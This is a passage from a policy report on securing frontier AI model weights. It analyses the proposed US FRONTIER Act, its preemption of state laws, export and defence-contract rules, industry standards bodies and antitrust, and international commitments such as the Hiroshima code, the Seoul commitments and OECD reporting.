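The fines are much larger than California's because each day counts as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. In the earlier invented example, a company saved $300 million a year by dropping a promised security measure. A year of daily fines at the maximum would cost it $365 million, more than it saved. A court could impose less, and the company could still avoid the fines by not making the promise.

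The federal ban on misleading statements is narrower than California's because it covers only the reports that accompany new models, and those reports don't have to discuss weight security. But the Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy of every framework, whereas a developer in California only has to keep the redacted passages on file. An expert in the federal office could therefore read the full description of a company's defences and ask why it omits insiders.

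### Judging whether security is good enough

Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's actual safeguards are adequate, and would report at least every six months. Unlike the auditor, it could criticise a company that fully follows a weak framework.

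The FRONTIER Act's definition of "adequate" is a problem because it accepts a company's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The $300 million measure in the example reduces the combined expected loss to the company and outsiders from $1.1 billion a year (5% of $22 billion) to $220 million (1%), so it is clearly worth its price. But if the model brought $5 billion a year in benefits, those benefits would exceed the expected loss even without the measure, and an IVO could find the company's security acceptable. The more useful a model is, the less security this test requires. A better test would be whether a further measure would prevent more harm than it costs.

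The consequences of a bad assessment are also unclear. A developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that response is enough. The bill provides fines for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or submit the required responses. It has no explicit fine for rejecting the IVO's recommendations, although the Under Secretary's regulations might require corrective action in some circumstances.

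A company with very weak security could face an emergency order instead. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension alone, like a recall in the EU, would do little to protect the weights. But the Secretary can make the order conditional on specified security measures, for instance by forbidding a company from running a model until it has limited how fast data can leave the cluster. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to ten years in prison.

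This power would be the federal government's only means of restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It is designed for emergencies, and ordinary bad security probably wouldn't qualify. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could grant renewals only after again finding that the danger was imminent. The Secretary would therefore struggle to use this power to keep a whole industry at SL3 for years.

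### What would happen to the state laws

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the intended targets are the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The bill would override state duties as soon as it became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If it became law on 1 March 2027, California would lose the power to enforce its framework duty that day, and no federal duty would replace it until March 2028. Developers also might not have to report incidents anywhere for the first six months, because the Under Secretary has 180 days to set up the reporting system. The bill should keep each state duty in force until the matching federal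 duty begins.

State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports, and they could sue developers that violate the federal law unless the US attorney general had already sued over the same violation. California could then enforce a federal framework duty that is stronger than its own, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

The three areas (disclosure, auditing and incident reporting) don't clearly include a requirement to *have* good security. If California adopted a baseline standard under which developers had to withstand OC3 attackers, it would fall outside all three. The state could probably enforce it, although a court might find that it conflicted with the federal scheme. California couldn't require outside audits to check compliance, so it would have to rely on whistleblowers, subpoenas and its own investigators. The bill would thus remove the laws that states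 have already passed but leave room for stricter ones.

In an outline of 19 November, Trahan has since proposed a different approach called "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not those that protect people more, according to Broadband Breakfast. Deciding which law is more protective would be easy for reports of weight theft, since the existing state duties are clearly weaker than the federal one. It would be harder to compare a state list of 30 controls with a federal requirement to withstand a certain attacker.

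| Proposal | What states could no longer do | Could a state still require a level of weight security? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Not during those three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Require disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date | Probably, but without requiring outside audits |
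| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Enforce laws weaker than the federal one | Yes, if it was more protective than the federal rule |

Civil society groups prefer the last approach. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards and asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The July text falls short of this unless the Under Secretary makes ambitious use of the power to set minimum requirements.

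The executive branch has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes that either the president or the commission can override state law. Colorado rewrote its AI law before a court could rule on a challenge to it. Developers in California would therefore be unwise to treat these measures as a reason to stop following SB 53.

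### Other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal by the same two sponsors (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That proposal, the draft Great American AI Act of June, would already have required developers to cover nonpublic weights in their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). IVOs would have checked companies' protections, including those for weights, twice a year. The FRONTIER Act limits this verification to very large developers, gives the others a simpler audit, and adds the emergency orders.

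The legal scholar Charlie Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill partly addresses this criticism by narrowing the override, but it also drops the three-year limit. If the federal office proved weak, states could not act again in the three areas until Congress passed another law.

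An earlier Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 5616), addressed security more directly, with a separate section on cybersecurity standards for frontier developers. A separate section avoids the dispute over whether an official's authority to regulate frameworks extends to security. Mitt Romney and other senators introduced the bill in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

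Senators were preparing a new AI safety bill in September 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were involved and that their bill was seen as the only proposal with a chance before 2027. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. No such measure had become law by the end of November.

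A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable precautions, and a court would decide afterwards what was reasonable. The duty could cover weight security without mentioning it. After a theft, the victims' lawyers could cite a published standard, such as a finished NIST overlay, and ask why the developer hadn't followed it. The standard would then matter in court even though no law required developers to follow it. But developers wouldn't know in advance which security level was enough, and victims would still have to show that the stolen model caused their losses.

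Any of these laws would need technical staff to support it. NIST's CAISI could draw on its work on data centre security to supply the details of a minimum security standard for weights. At present, a future administration could close CAISI without asking Congress. In June the House science committee approved a separate bill by Obernolte that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

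### Executive orders and export rules

The main executive measure on frontier models is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. It calls on developers to submit their models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August, the White House finalised the framework for these reviews, which test models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

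These reviews concern what a model can do rather than how well its developer guards it, but the results could still help with security. If government testers found that a model was exceptionally good at hacking, its developer would have a strong reason to protect the weights better before release, and officials could warn the developer about foreign agencies that wanted them. Nothing made public so far shows that the order or the framework sets a level of weight security.

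The White House has shared an outline of the unpublished framework with a handful of technology companies, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for the text, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Keeping the tests secret is understandable, since a developer that knew them could prepare its model to pass, but secrecy is harder to justify for any security conditions, because companies that haven't seen them can't meet them. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen the order and argued that the public should have verifiable evidence instead of having to rely on "institutional faith".

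An export regulation came closer to a binding rule on weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion under existing law, restricting exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most capable closed models. A company that wanted to run such a model in a foreign data centre would have had to meet the regulation's security standards for storing the weights there.

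The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of it, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Even if enforced, the rule would have left a large gap, because an export rule doesn't govern how a company stores weights in the United States. A developer could have kept its main copy on a poorly protected cluster in Texas. The rule is still a useful precedent, because a later administration could again attach security conditions to export licences. A company that wanted to serve foreign customers from data centres in their own countries would then have to meet those conditions.

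The export controls that the government placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are less relevant here because they limit who the company may transfer its models to and don't require it to protect the weights from theft.

### Conditions in defence contracts

The government can also demand security as a customer. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. Under Section 1513, the framework must cover insider threats, supply chain weaknesses, tampering and theft. The department must then write the requirements into its contracts, and it can build on its existing contractor certification. The act's intelligence provisions direct the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by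 foreign states. Congress was still working on the fiscal 2027 act in early December 2026.

This is the only one of these federal measures in force that is aimed at how AI suppliers protect their systems. A contract can also be far more specific than a statute. The department could require a named level, set a maximum speed for data leaving a cluster and send its own inspectors, and a company that had accepted the contract would have no grounds to object. The agency's guidance binds a developer only if a contract or regulation refers to it.

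The weakness of a contract requirement is that it may not cover every copy of a model. A developer might run a separate, well-protected copy for the military and keep the copies its researchers use on an ordinary cluster. Both contain much the same weights, so a thief would target the cluster. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover every copy of the model and of any closely related model, including those the department never uses. Companies would resist such a broad condition, and one with enough commercial customers could give up the contract.

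States could use the same approach. The FRONTIER Act explicitly leaves them free to set rules for the AI their own governments buy. Even under the July text, California could refuse to buy from any developer that hadn't shown it could withstand OC3 attackers. The lost sales would matter little to the largest companies, but a public refusal might worry their other customers.

### Proposals that would go further

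OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, proposes a national scheme that combines tests for severe risks, transparency reports that outsiders can compare, third-party audits and a condition for selling to the government. Such a law would bind OpenAI, among other companies, so the company's support shows that a federal scheme is politically possible. OpenAI also has an interest in a single national framework that it helped to design.

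OpenAI's second blueprint extends the duty to secure systems beyond developers to inference providers, the companies that host and run models for others. This would close a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which puts no direct duty on a host that hasn't trained a frontier model itself, even though the host holds a working copy of the model's weights. The developer could impose security terms by contract, but the government would have to pursue the developer if the host was careless.

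The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the most important parts of the June blueprint depend on methods that don't exist yet. There are no agreed ways to measure whether AI is improving itself or escaping control, and no certified assessors to carry out the audits. The institute expects both to take several years to develop, but the blueprint covers them in single sentences. A law that required audits before they were ready could produce certificates that mean very little. The same objection applies to the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act, although that bill delays the assessments until a year after the government licenses an IVO able to take on the work.

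An unsigned proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would place teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models to enforce the safeguards for its hazard levels. The proposal compares them to the examiners at large banks and the Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories. The federal examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft.

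Permanent examiners could notice things that an annual auditor would miss, such as a new connection to outside storage or an emergency account that nobody closed. They could also see how the weights were protected during training, months before a model's release. But the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay very well. Examiners who spend years in one company may also come to see its problems as the company does, and each would be another insider whom a foreign state could try to recruit. The proposal doesn't explain how to handle these risks, or which safeguards each hazard level would require.

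Any of these schemes could sensibly begin with weight security, because more of the necessary methods already exist. Auditors know how to check a list of controls, and testers can imitate attackers up to about OC3. A federal law could require both audits and tests within a year or two, then add the assessments of self-improvement and loss of control once someone has worked out how to do them.

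## Agreeing on shared practices through industry bodies

Developers can also set security requirements among themselves. An industry body can write a standard that its members adopt without waiting for a legislature. The people writing it would know how frontier training clusters work, but they would have a conflict of interest because the rules would apply to their own employers.

Industry standards tend to develop in four steps. Companies share information about attacks, publish the practices that work, agree on a minimum, and then have someone certify which companies meet it. In the payment card industry, for example, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies merged their separate security programmes into one standard in 2004, and later founded a council that maintains it and approves auditors. Shops comply because otherwise they can face fines or lose the right to accept cards. No industry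 body has such power over AI developers. AI developers would also be writing a standard for themselves, whereas the card companies wrote theirs mainly for other businesses.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has published

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum still had the same six members when its executive director testified to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). Its mandates include identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards.

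The Forum has made the most progress on sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement, signed by all its members, that covers flaws in models, dangerous capabilities and attempts to gain unauthorised access to models. A member that noticed an attempt to steal its weights could therefore tell the others who might be responsible and how the attacker got in.

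Such a warning can remove a risk that no developer can remove alone. In the earlier example of a shared weakness, the yearly chance of at least one theft stayed at 5% when only one developer fixed the flaw. If that developer warned the other four and they fixed the flaw in time, that risk would disappear.

But members decide what to share, and only members receive it. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards). It also announces a trial with frontier companies outside the Forum. It doesn't give the number of warnings or an example of a warning preventing a theft. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement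 isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a member that withholds a warning faces any penalty.

The Frontier Model Forum's main published advice on protecting weights is *Foundational Security Practices*, from July 2024. It recommends encrypting stored weights, giving people and software only the access they need, and requiring at least two administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks. It also recommends programmes to detect insider threats, and independent audits even where no law requires them. These controls are sensible, but the document doesn't name a class of attacker or a security level, and it warns that the advice "may not apply to all firms in all situations". A member that ignored the advice would break no commitment, and nobody checks whether members follow it.

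The Forum presented that document as the first in a series that would go into more detail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to July 2026, includes later security papers on AI agents and on distillation (training a copycat model on a rival model's answers), but none of the titles on the list concerns security levels for weights. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), also from the Forum, says that each member has published its own frontier AI framework, but these are separate promises. The Forum appears to have shared information and published practices on weight security without agreeing on a minimum.

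The Forum has gone further on misuse than on weight security. Members used the information they had shared to write joint guidance on prompts that could help with cyber or biological attacks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Forum proposed a scale that grades jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use. One likely reason is that a company takes little risk in describing a jailbreak it has already fixed, but explaining how it guards its weights would show its rivals, and anyone who hacked those rivals, where it is weak.

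### Other consortia and a planned standards authority

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), hosted by the standards organisation OASIS, has a wider membership that includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of its guidance is for companies that use AI, but its work on signing models applies to the weights. A developer adds a digital signature to the file, and anyone who loads the file can check that it hasn't been altered. Signing helps against tampering but not against theft, because a stolen copy still works.

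The Cloud Security Alliance has come closer to certification. Its AI Controls Matrix of 2025 lists 243 controls, which address model theft among other threats. Under the alliance's STAR programme, companies can publish a self-assessment or go on to an outside assessment. But the matrix is a checklist of controls for AI companies of every kind, so a good result wouldn't show which attackers a frontier developer could withstand.

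The Open Secure AI Alliance, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed guidelines called SAFE in August 2026, when it had more than 120 members (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which hold some of the most valuable closed weights, were absent when the alliance started (Uko, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). Unless they have joined since, they aren't committed to its guidelines.

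Those three companies are planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They don't appear to have announced a launch yet. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Work on voluntary commitments could include weight security, since several companies make promises about it in their policies, but the reports don't mention a security level.

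The planned Standards Authority for frontier AI is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers. The law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. A broker expelled from FINRA loses most of its business, whereas an AI developer could leave the new authority and carry on as before unless its customers or insurers objected. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The authority's enforcement powers are still unknown.

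| Document or plan | Step | Commitment by members | Attacker or level named | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | Sharing information | Signed by all six, but sharing is voluntary | None | No known outside check |
| Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* | Publishing practices | None | None | Nobody |
| CoSAI's work on signing models | Publishing practices | None | None | Nobody |
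| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | Certification against a general checklist | None, unless a company opts in | Model theft as a threat, but no class of attacker | The company or an outside assessor |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned minimum and certification | Undecided | None so far | Auditors that the authority certifies |

### Why competitors may write a standard together

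US antitrust law prohibits some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, whatever their purpose. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Security standards would normally fall under this rule, because customers gain from better security and the companies still compete on everything else. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, lists coordination on standards and safety testing among the kinds of AI collaboration that often help competition.

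Companies can still misuse a standard. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a US standards body with people who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its safety code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. A standard for weight security would be easier to defend if outsiders could help write it and it accepted any method that gave equal protection. Requiring a particular chip or cloud service could shut out competitors for no good reason.

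### Agreements on security and agreements to slow down

An agreement to develop AI more slowly is legally riskier. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei had urged the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs allege that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

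A common security standard might also delay some models, because companies would have to install protections first. Whether it amounts to an agreement to slow down depends largely on how the companies write it. Suppose an industry body adopted this invented clause:

> Members shall protect stored weights so that an OC3 attacker would be unlikely to obtain them.

Each member could still train and release models whenever it liked, and a company that improved its security quickly would gain an advantage. A different clause would remove that freedom:

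> No member shall train a more capable model until every member has reached SL4.

This restricts what the companies produce, even though its purpose is security. A member that reached SL4 early would have to wait for the slowest member, which is close to what the plaintiffs object to. A standard can have the same effect without mentioning a delay. If members agreed to train new models only at SL5, and nobody could reach SL5 for three years, the agreement would stop them from training new models for those three years.

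Members can lower the legal risk by keeping prices, release dates and individual security budgets out of their discussions. This makes it harder for them to decide whether a control is worth its cost, but an independent adviser could collect the figures and show members only the average.

### The debate over an exemption

Companies' lawyers are cautious even about sharing security information. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped shape a bill on the subject, reports that in late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. It also quotes Meserole's testimony that antitrust concerns have kept Forum members from discussing how to counter distillation. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, so the law may explain only part of their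 silence.

A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. It probably covers attempts to hack into servers that hold model weights, since these are ordinary cyber threats. But ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that political objections were holding up the law's long-term renewal.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create a wider exemption. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in July, and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. It covers theft by states such as China and Russia, and explicitly treats copying weights as unauthorised access. Companies could exchange information and assistance about these risks in good faith, but they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before agreeing to delay or limit a model. In either case,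 they would have to prove that security was their only purpose.

An agreed minimum for weight security doesn't clearly fit either part of the bill, because it is more than an exchange of information, and requiring encryption of weights doesn't delay or limit a model. Members might therefore have to rely on the rule of reason for the agreement that matters most here. The bill's sponsors could fix this by adding security standards to the first part, provided that any developer could help write them.

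Opinion on exemptions is divided. Amodei wants a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the companies can start without one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has ruled out any exemption for such powerful companies. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others have urged the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance on such cooperation, according to Just Security. Guidance would reassure companies about action by the two agencies but wouldn't protect them from private lawsuits such as the September case. The case for an exemption is weaker for security standards than for joint delays, because existing law probably allows a fair standard, so developers don't need to wait for Congress before writing one.

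### How an industry document could gain legal force

California, New York and Illinois already require large developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices". Suppose the Forum agreed that two people must approve every transfer of weights, and a company's framework promised to do this. The state could then penalise the company for breaking that promise, so the Forum would in effect have written an enforceable rule that no legislature had voted on.

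*Foundational Security Practices* might already have some influence of this kind. An attorney general could ask the hypothetical company that gave 400 researchers the same password why it ignored the paper's advice to limit access. The company could reply that six members aren't the whole industry, or quote the paper's warning that the advice may not apply to every firm. It would find it much harder to dismiss a document that names who must follow it and what they must do.

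An industry standard could also protect a careless company. If Congress imposed a duty of care, a developer sued after a theft could argue that it had done everything its industry considered reasonable. A court wouldn't have to agree, but a weak standard would make it harder for the victims to win.

### Expertise and self-interest

The companies know what a regulator would struggle to learn from outside, such as which controls researchers tend to bypass and which attacks are common. RAND relied on this knowledge when it interviewed employees of frontier companies. A standard written without this knowledge might look strict but fail in a real training cluster.

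Members risk agreeing only on what they already do. *Foundational Security Practices* draws on what members had published and describes how they "currently approach" security. The description is useful, but making it a minimum would require little change from members.

Requiring agreement can weaken a standard further. Suppose four of five members limit how fast data can leave their clusters and the fifth doesn't. If every member has to approve the standard, they will probably leave the limit out, although it could have stopped the hypothetical theft of two terabytes in under three minutes. A majority vote would keep the limit in, but the fifth member could then leave the body.

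A minimum standard that an industry body's members can easily meet can be expensive for other developers. A rule requiring each developer to staff its own security centre day and night would cost the largest companies almost nothing extra, because they already have one, but a startup might not be able to afford it. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading US labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere is right to ask who writes the rules, even though it competes with these labs.

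Giving customers, insurers and independent security researchers a vote would help with both problems. A government could provide a stronger safeguard by choosing the class of attacker to defend against, such as OC3, and letting the industry body propose the controls. Members then couldn't lower the target to match the security they already had.

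## Aligning international commitments and national rules

Governments have also obtained voluntary commitments from developers, first at the White House and then at a series of international meetings. Later laws on model weights use much of the same wording. A developer that sells in both Europe and the United States therefore has to work out how several similar texts differ.

### From the White House to New Delhi

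In July 2023 seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration. One was to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

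The July promise covers only models more powerful than GPT-4 and others available at the time. Companies agreed to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, and run an insider threat programme that matches the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. This standard is weak because it ignores the harm to people outside the company. The promise mentions cyber threats and insiders but doesn't specify a class of attacker. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* links the promise to warnings from senior US officials that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models.

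The companies also promised to publish reports on their models' abilities and safety tests, but these reports needn't cover weight security. All the promises last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. A company could argue that California's law ended the promise on weights in January 2026, even though that law sets no minimum level of security.

The G7 countries adopted similar language in October 2023 in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Under the code, developers should keep weights "in an appropriately secure environment with limited access" to prevent unsanctioned release and unauthorised access. The code also covers algorithms, servers and datasets, and calls for physical security and regular reviews. Insiders are the only type of attacker it mentions, and each country may implement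 it differently.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments repeat the White House promise almost word for word and add that the companies' plans for keeping risks down will include "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". This addition is more demanding because it is tied to risk thresholds. Each company promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if nothing can keep severe risks below the threshold at which they become intolerable. A company that took this promise seriously would have to estimate how likely theft was. But the companies choose their own thresholds, and the text doesn't specify what kind of attacker the controls should stop.

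The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks and explain how they carry them out. They may leave out details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive business information, but should share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The commitments don't appoint anyone to check that they do. At least 12 companies had frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Every policy examined in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) commits its developer to securing weights against increasingly sophisticated adversaries.

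Later summits added little. The Paris statement of February 2025, which the US and the UK declined to sign, doesn't mention weights. In February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that called for secure and robust AI but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that leading companies also endorsed two voluntary commitments there. One concerns evidence about how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in the global agenda from safety towards adoption and development.

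Some countries have their own comparable texts. The UK government wanted its voluntary code on the cyber security of AI to inform a global standard, and ETSI built its baseline on that code. The government also promised binding requirements for the few companies with the most powerful models, but no such law appears to be in force. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Those risks could include theft, but the act doesn't single out weights. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published voluntary guidelines in 2024 that advise organisations to track and secure their models along with other AI assets. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, was one of the original Seoul signatories, which is the clearest Chinese link to the international wording.

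### What companies told the OECD

Only the Hiroshima code has a standing international reporting system. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, launched it in February 2025 as a voluntary questionnaire. The *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asks how a company protects its most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights". It also asks about insider threats and how often the company reviews its security, but not which attackers the company could withstand.

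The largest developers first answered in April 2025, and their answers on weights are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* gives the most detail. The company grants access only to people whose roles require it, uses cryptographic protections and real-time monitoring, and has an outside auditor review its security at least once a year. OpenAI also calls unreleased weights "core intellectual property", a phrase from the White House promise. It aligns its practices with ISO 27001, SOC 2, SP 800-53 and FedRAMP, all of which leave gaps in protecting weights.

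Google's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says that the company stores its frontier models on its own infrastructure, monitors that infrastructure around the clock and has a dedicated team for insider threats. It doesn't specify who may read the weights. Anthropic's answer in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* refers readers to the company's own Transparency Hub. A customer couldn't tell from these answers which company's weights would be harder to steal.

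The OECD publishes companies' reports without reviewing or verifying them, and tells companies to leave out confidential information. A company with excellent but secret defences may therefore look much like one with poor defences. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20 organisations' reports. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) noted that it found wide variation, partly because the questionnaire was so unstructured.

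A revised questionnaire followed in May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it is more structured and has different questions for developers and for companies that only use AI. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. New reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared in October 2026, along with reports from a South Korean preparatory school and RATP, the Paris transport operator. Because the participants vary so much, the OECD can't easily turn the questionnaire into a detailed examination of frontier developers.

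### Where the texts differ

| Text | What the developer protects | Threat named | Level named | Legal force | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Proprietary and unreleased weights | Cyber threats and insiders | None | Voluntary | When regulations cover substantially the same issues |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Weights, algorithms, servers and datasets | Unsanctioned release, unauthorised access, insiders | None | Voluntary | Not stated |
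| Seoul, 2024 | Unreleased weights | Cyber threats and insiders | None; the company sets risk thresholds | Voluntary | Not stated |
| EU code, 2025 | Model parameters and physical infrastructure | At least roughly OC3 outsiders, and insiders | The developer's own security goal | Optional way to meet a legal duty | When the developer deletes the weights, the public can download them, or a better model is downloadable |
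| California, New York and Illinois | Unreleased weights | Modification or transfer by internal or external parties | None | Binding duty to publish practices and follow them | Not stated, but "unreleased" implies an end at release |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Nonpublic weights | Unauthorised modification or transfer | None, though regulations might set one | Binding if it becomes law | Not stated, but "nonpublic" implies an end at publication |

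Few of these differences are conflicts. A developer can usually satisfy every text by following the strictest one, because none of them forbids a protection that another requires.

"Unreleased" and "nonpublic" are harder to reconcile, because a company that sells access to a model through an app has released the model but not its weights. The White House text uses "release" in both senses. It lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among "currently released models", although their developers had never published the weights, and it also asks companies to prevent the "unsanctioned release" of weights, which must mean a leak. In 2023 the word "proprietary" reduced this ambiguity, since the weights of a model on sale are still proprietary. The three state laws kept "unreleased" but omitted "proprietary".

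"Unreleased" is more naturally read as "unpublished," and on that reading the state laws and the FRONTIER Act protect the same weights and differ only in phrasing. If the word covered only models not yet on sale, the state duty would end on launch day, which would make little sense for a rule against theft. A legislature could remove the doubt by replacing "unreleased."

The EU and state rules differ in substance on when the duty ends and when a theft must be reported. In the EU, a rival can end a developer's commitment by publishing the weights of a better model, but this has no effect on the state duties. The EU code also requires developers to report a theft even if nobody is hurt.

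The rules come closest to conflicting over secrecy. The AI Office expects a nearly complete account of a developer's defences, while the states want a public one. Both allow enough redaction for a developer to comply, but the EU exception covers only redactions that national security law requires. If a developer used classified US help to reach SL4, it might have to withhold details of some defences from the AI Office, which would then have to judge the developer's security without a full account of it.

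### One security programme for several rules

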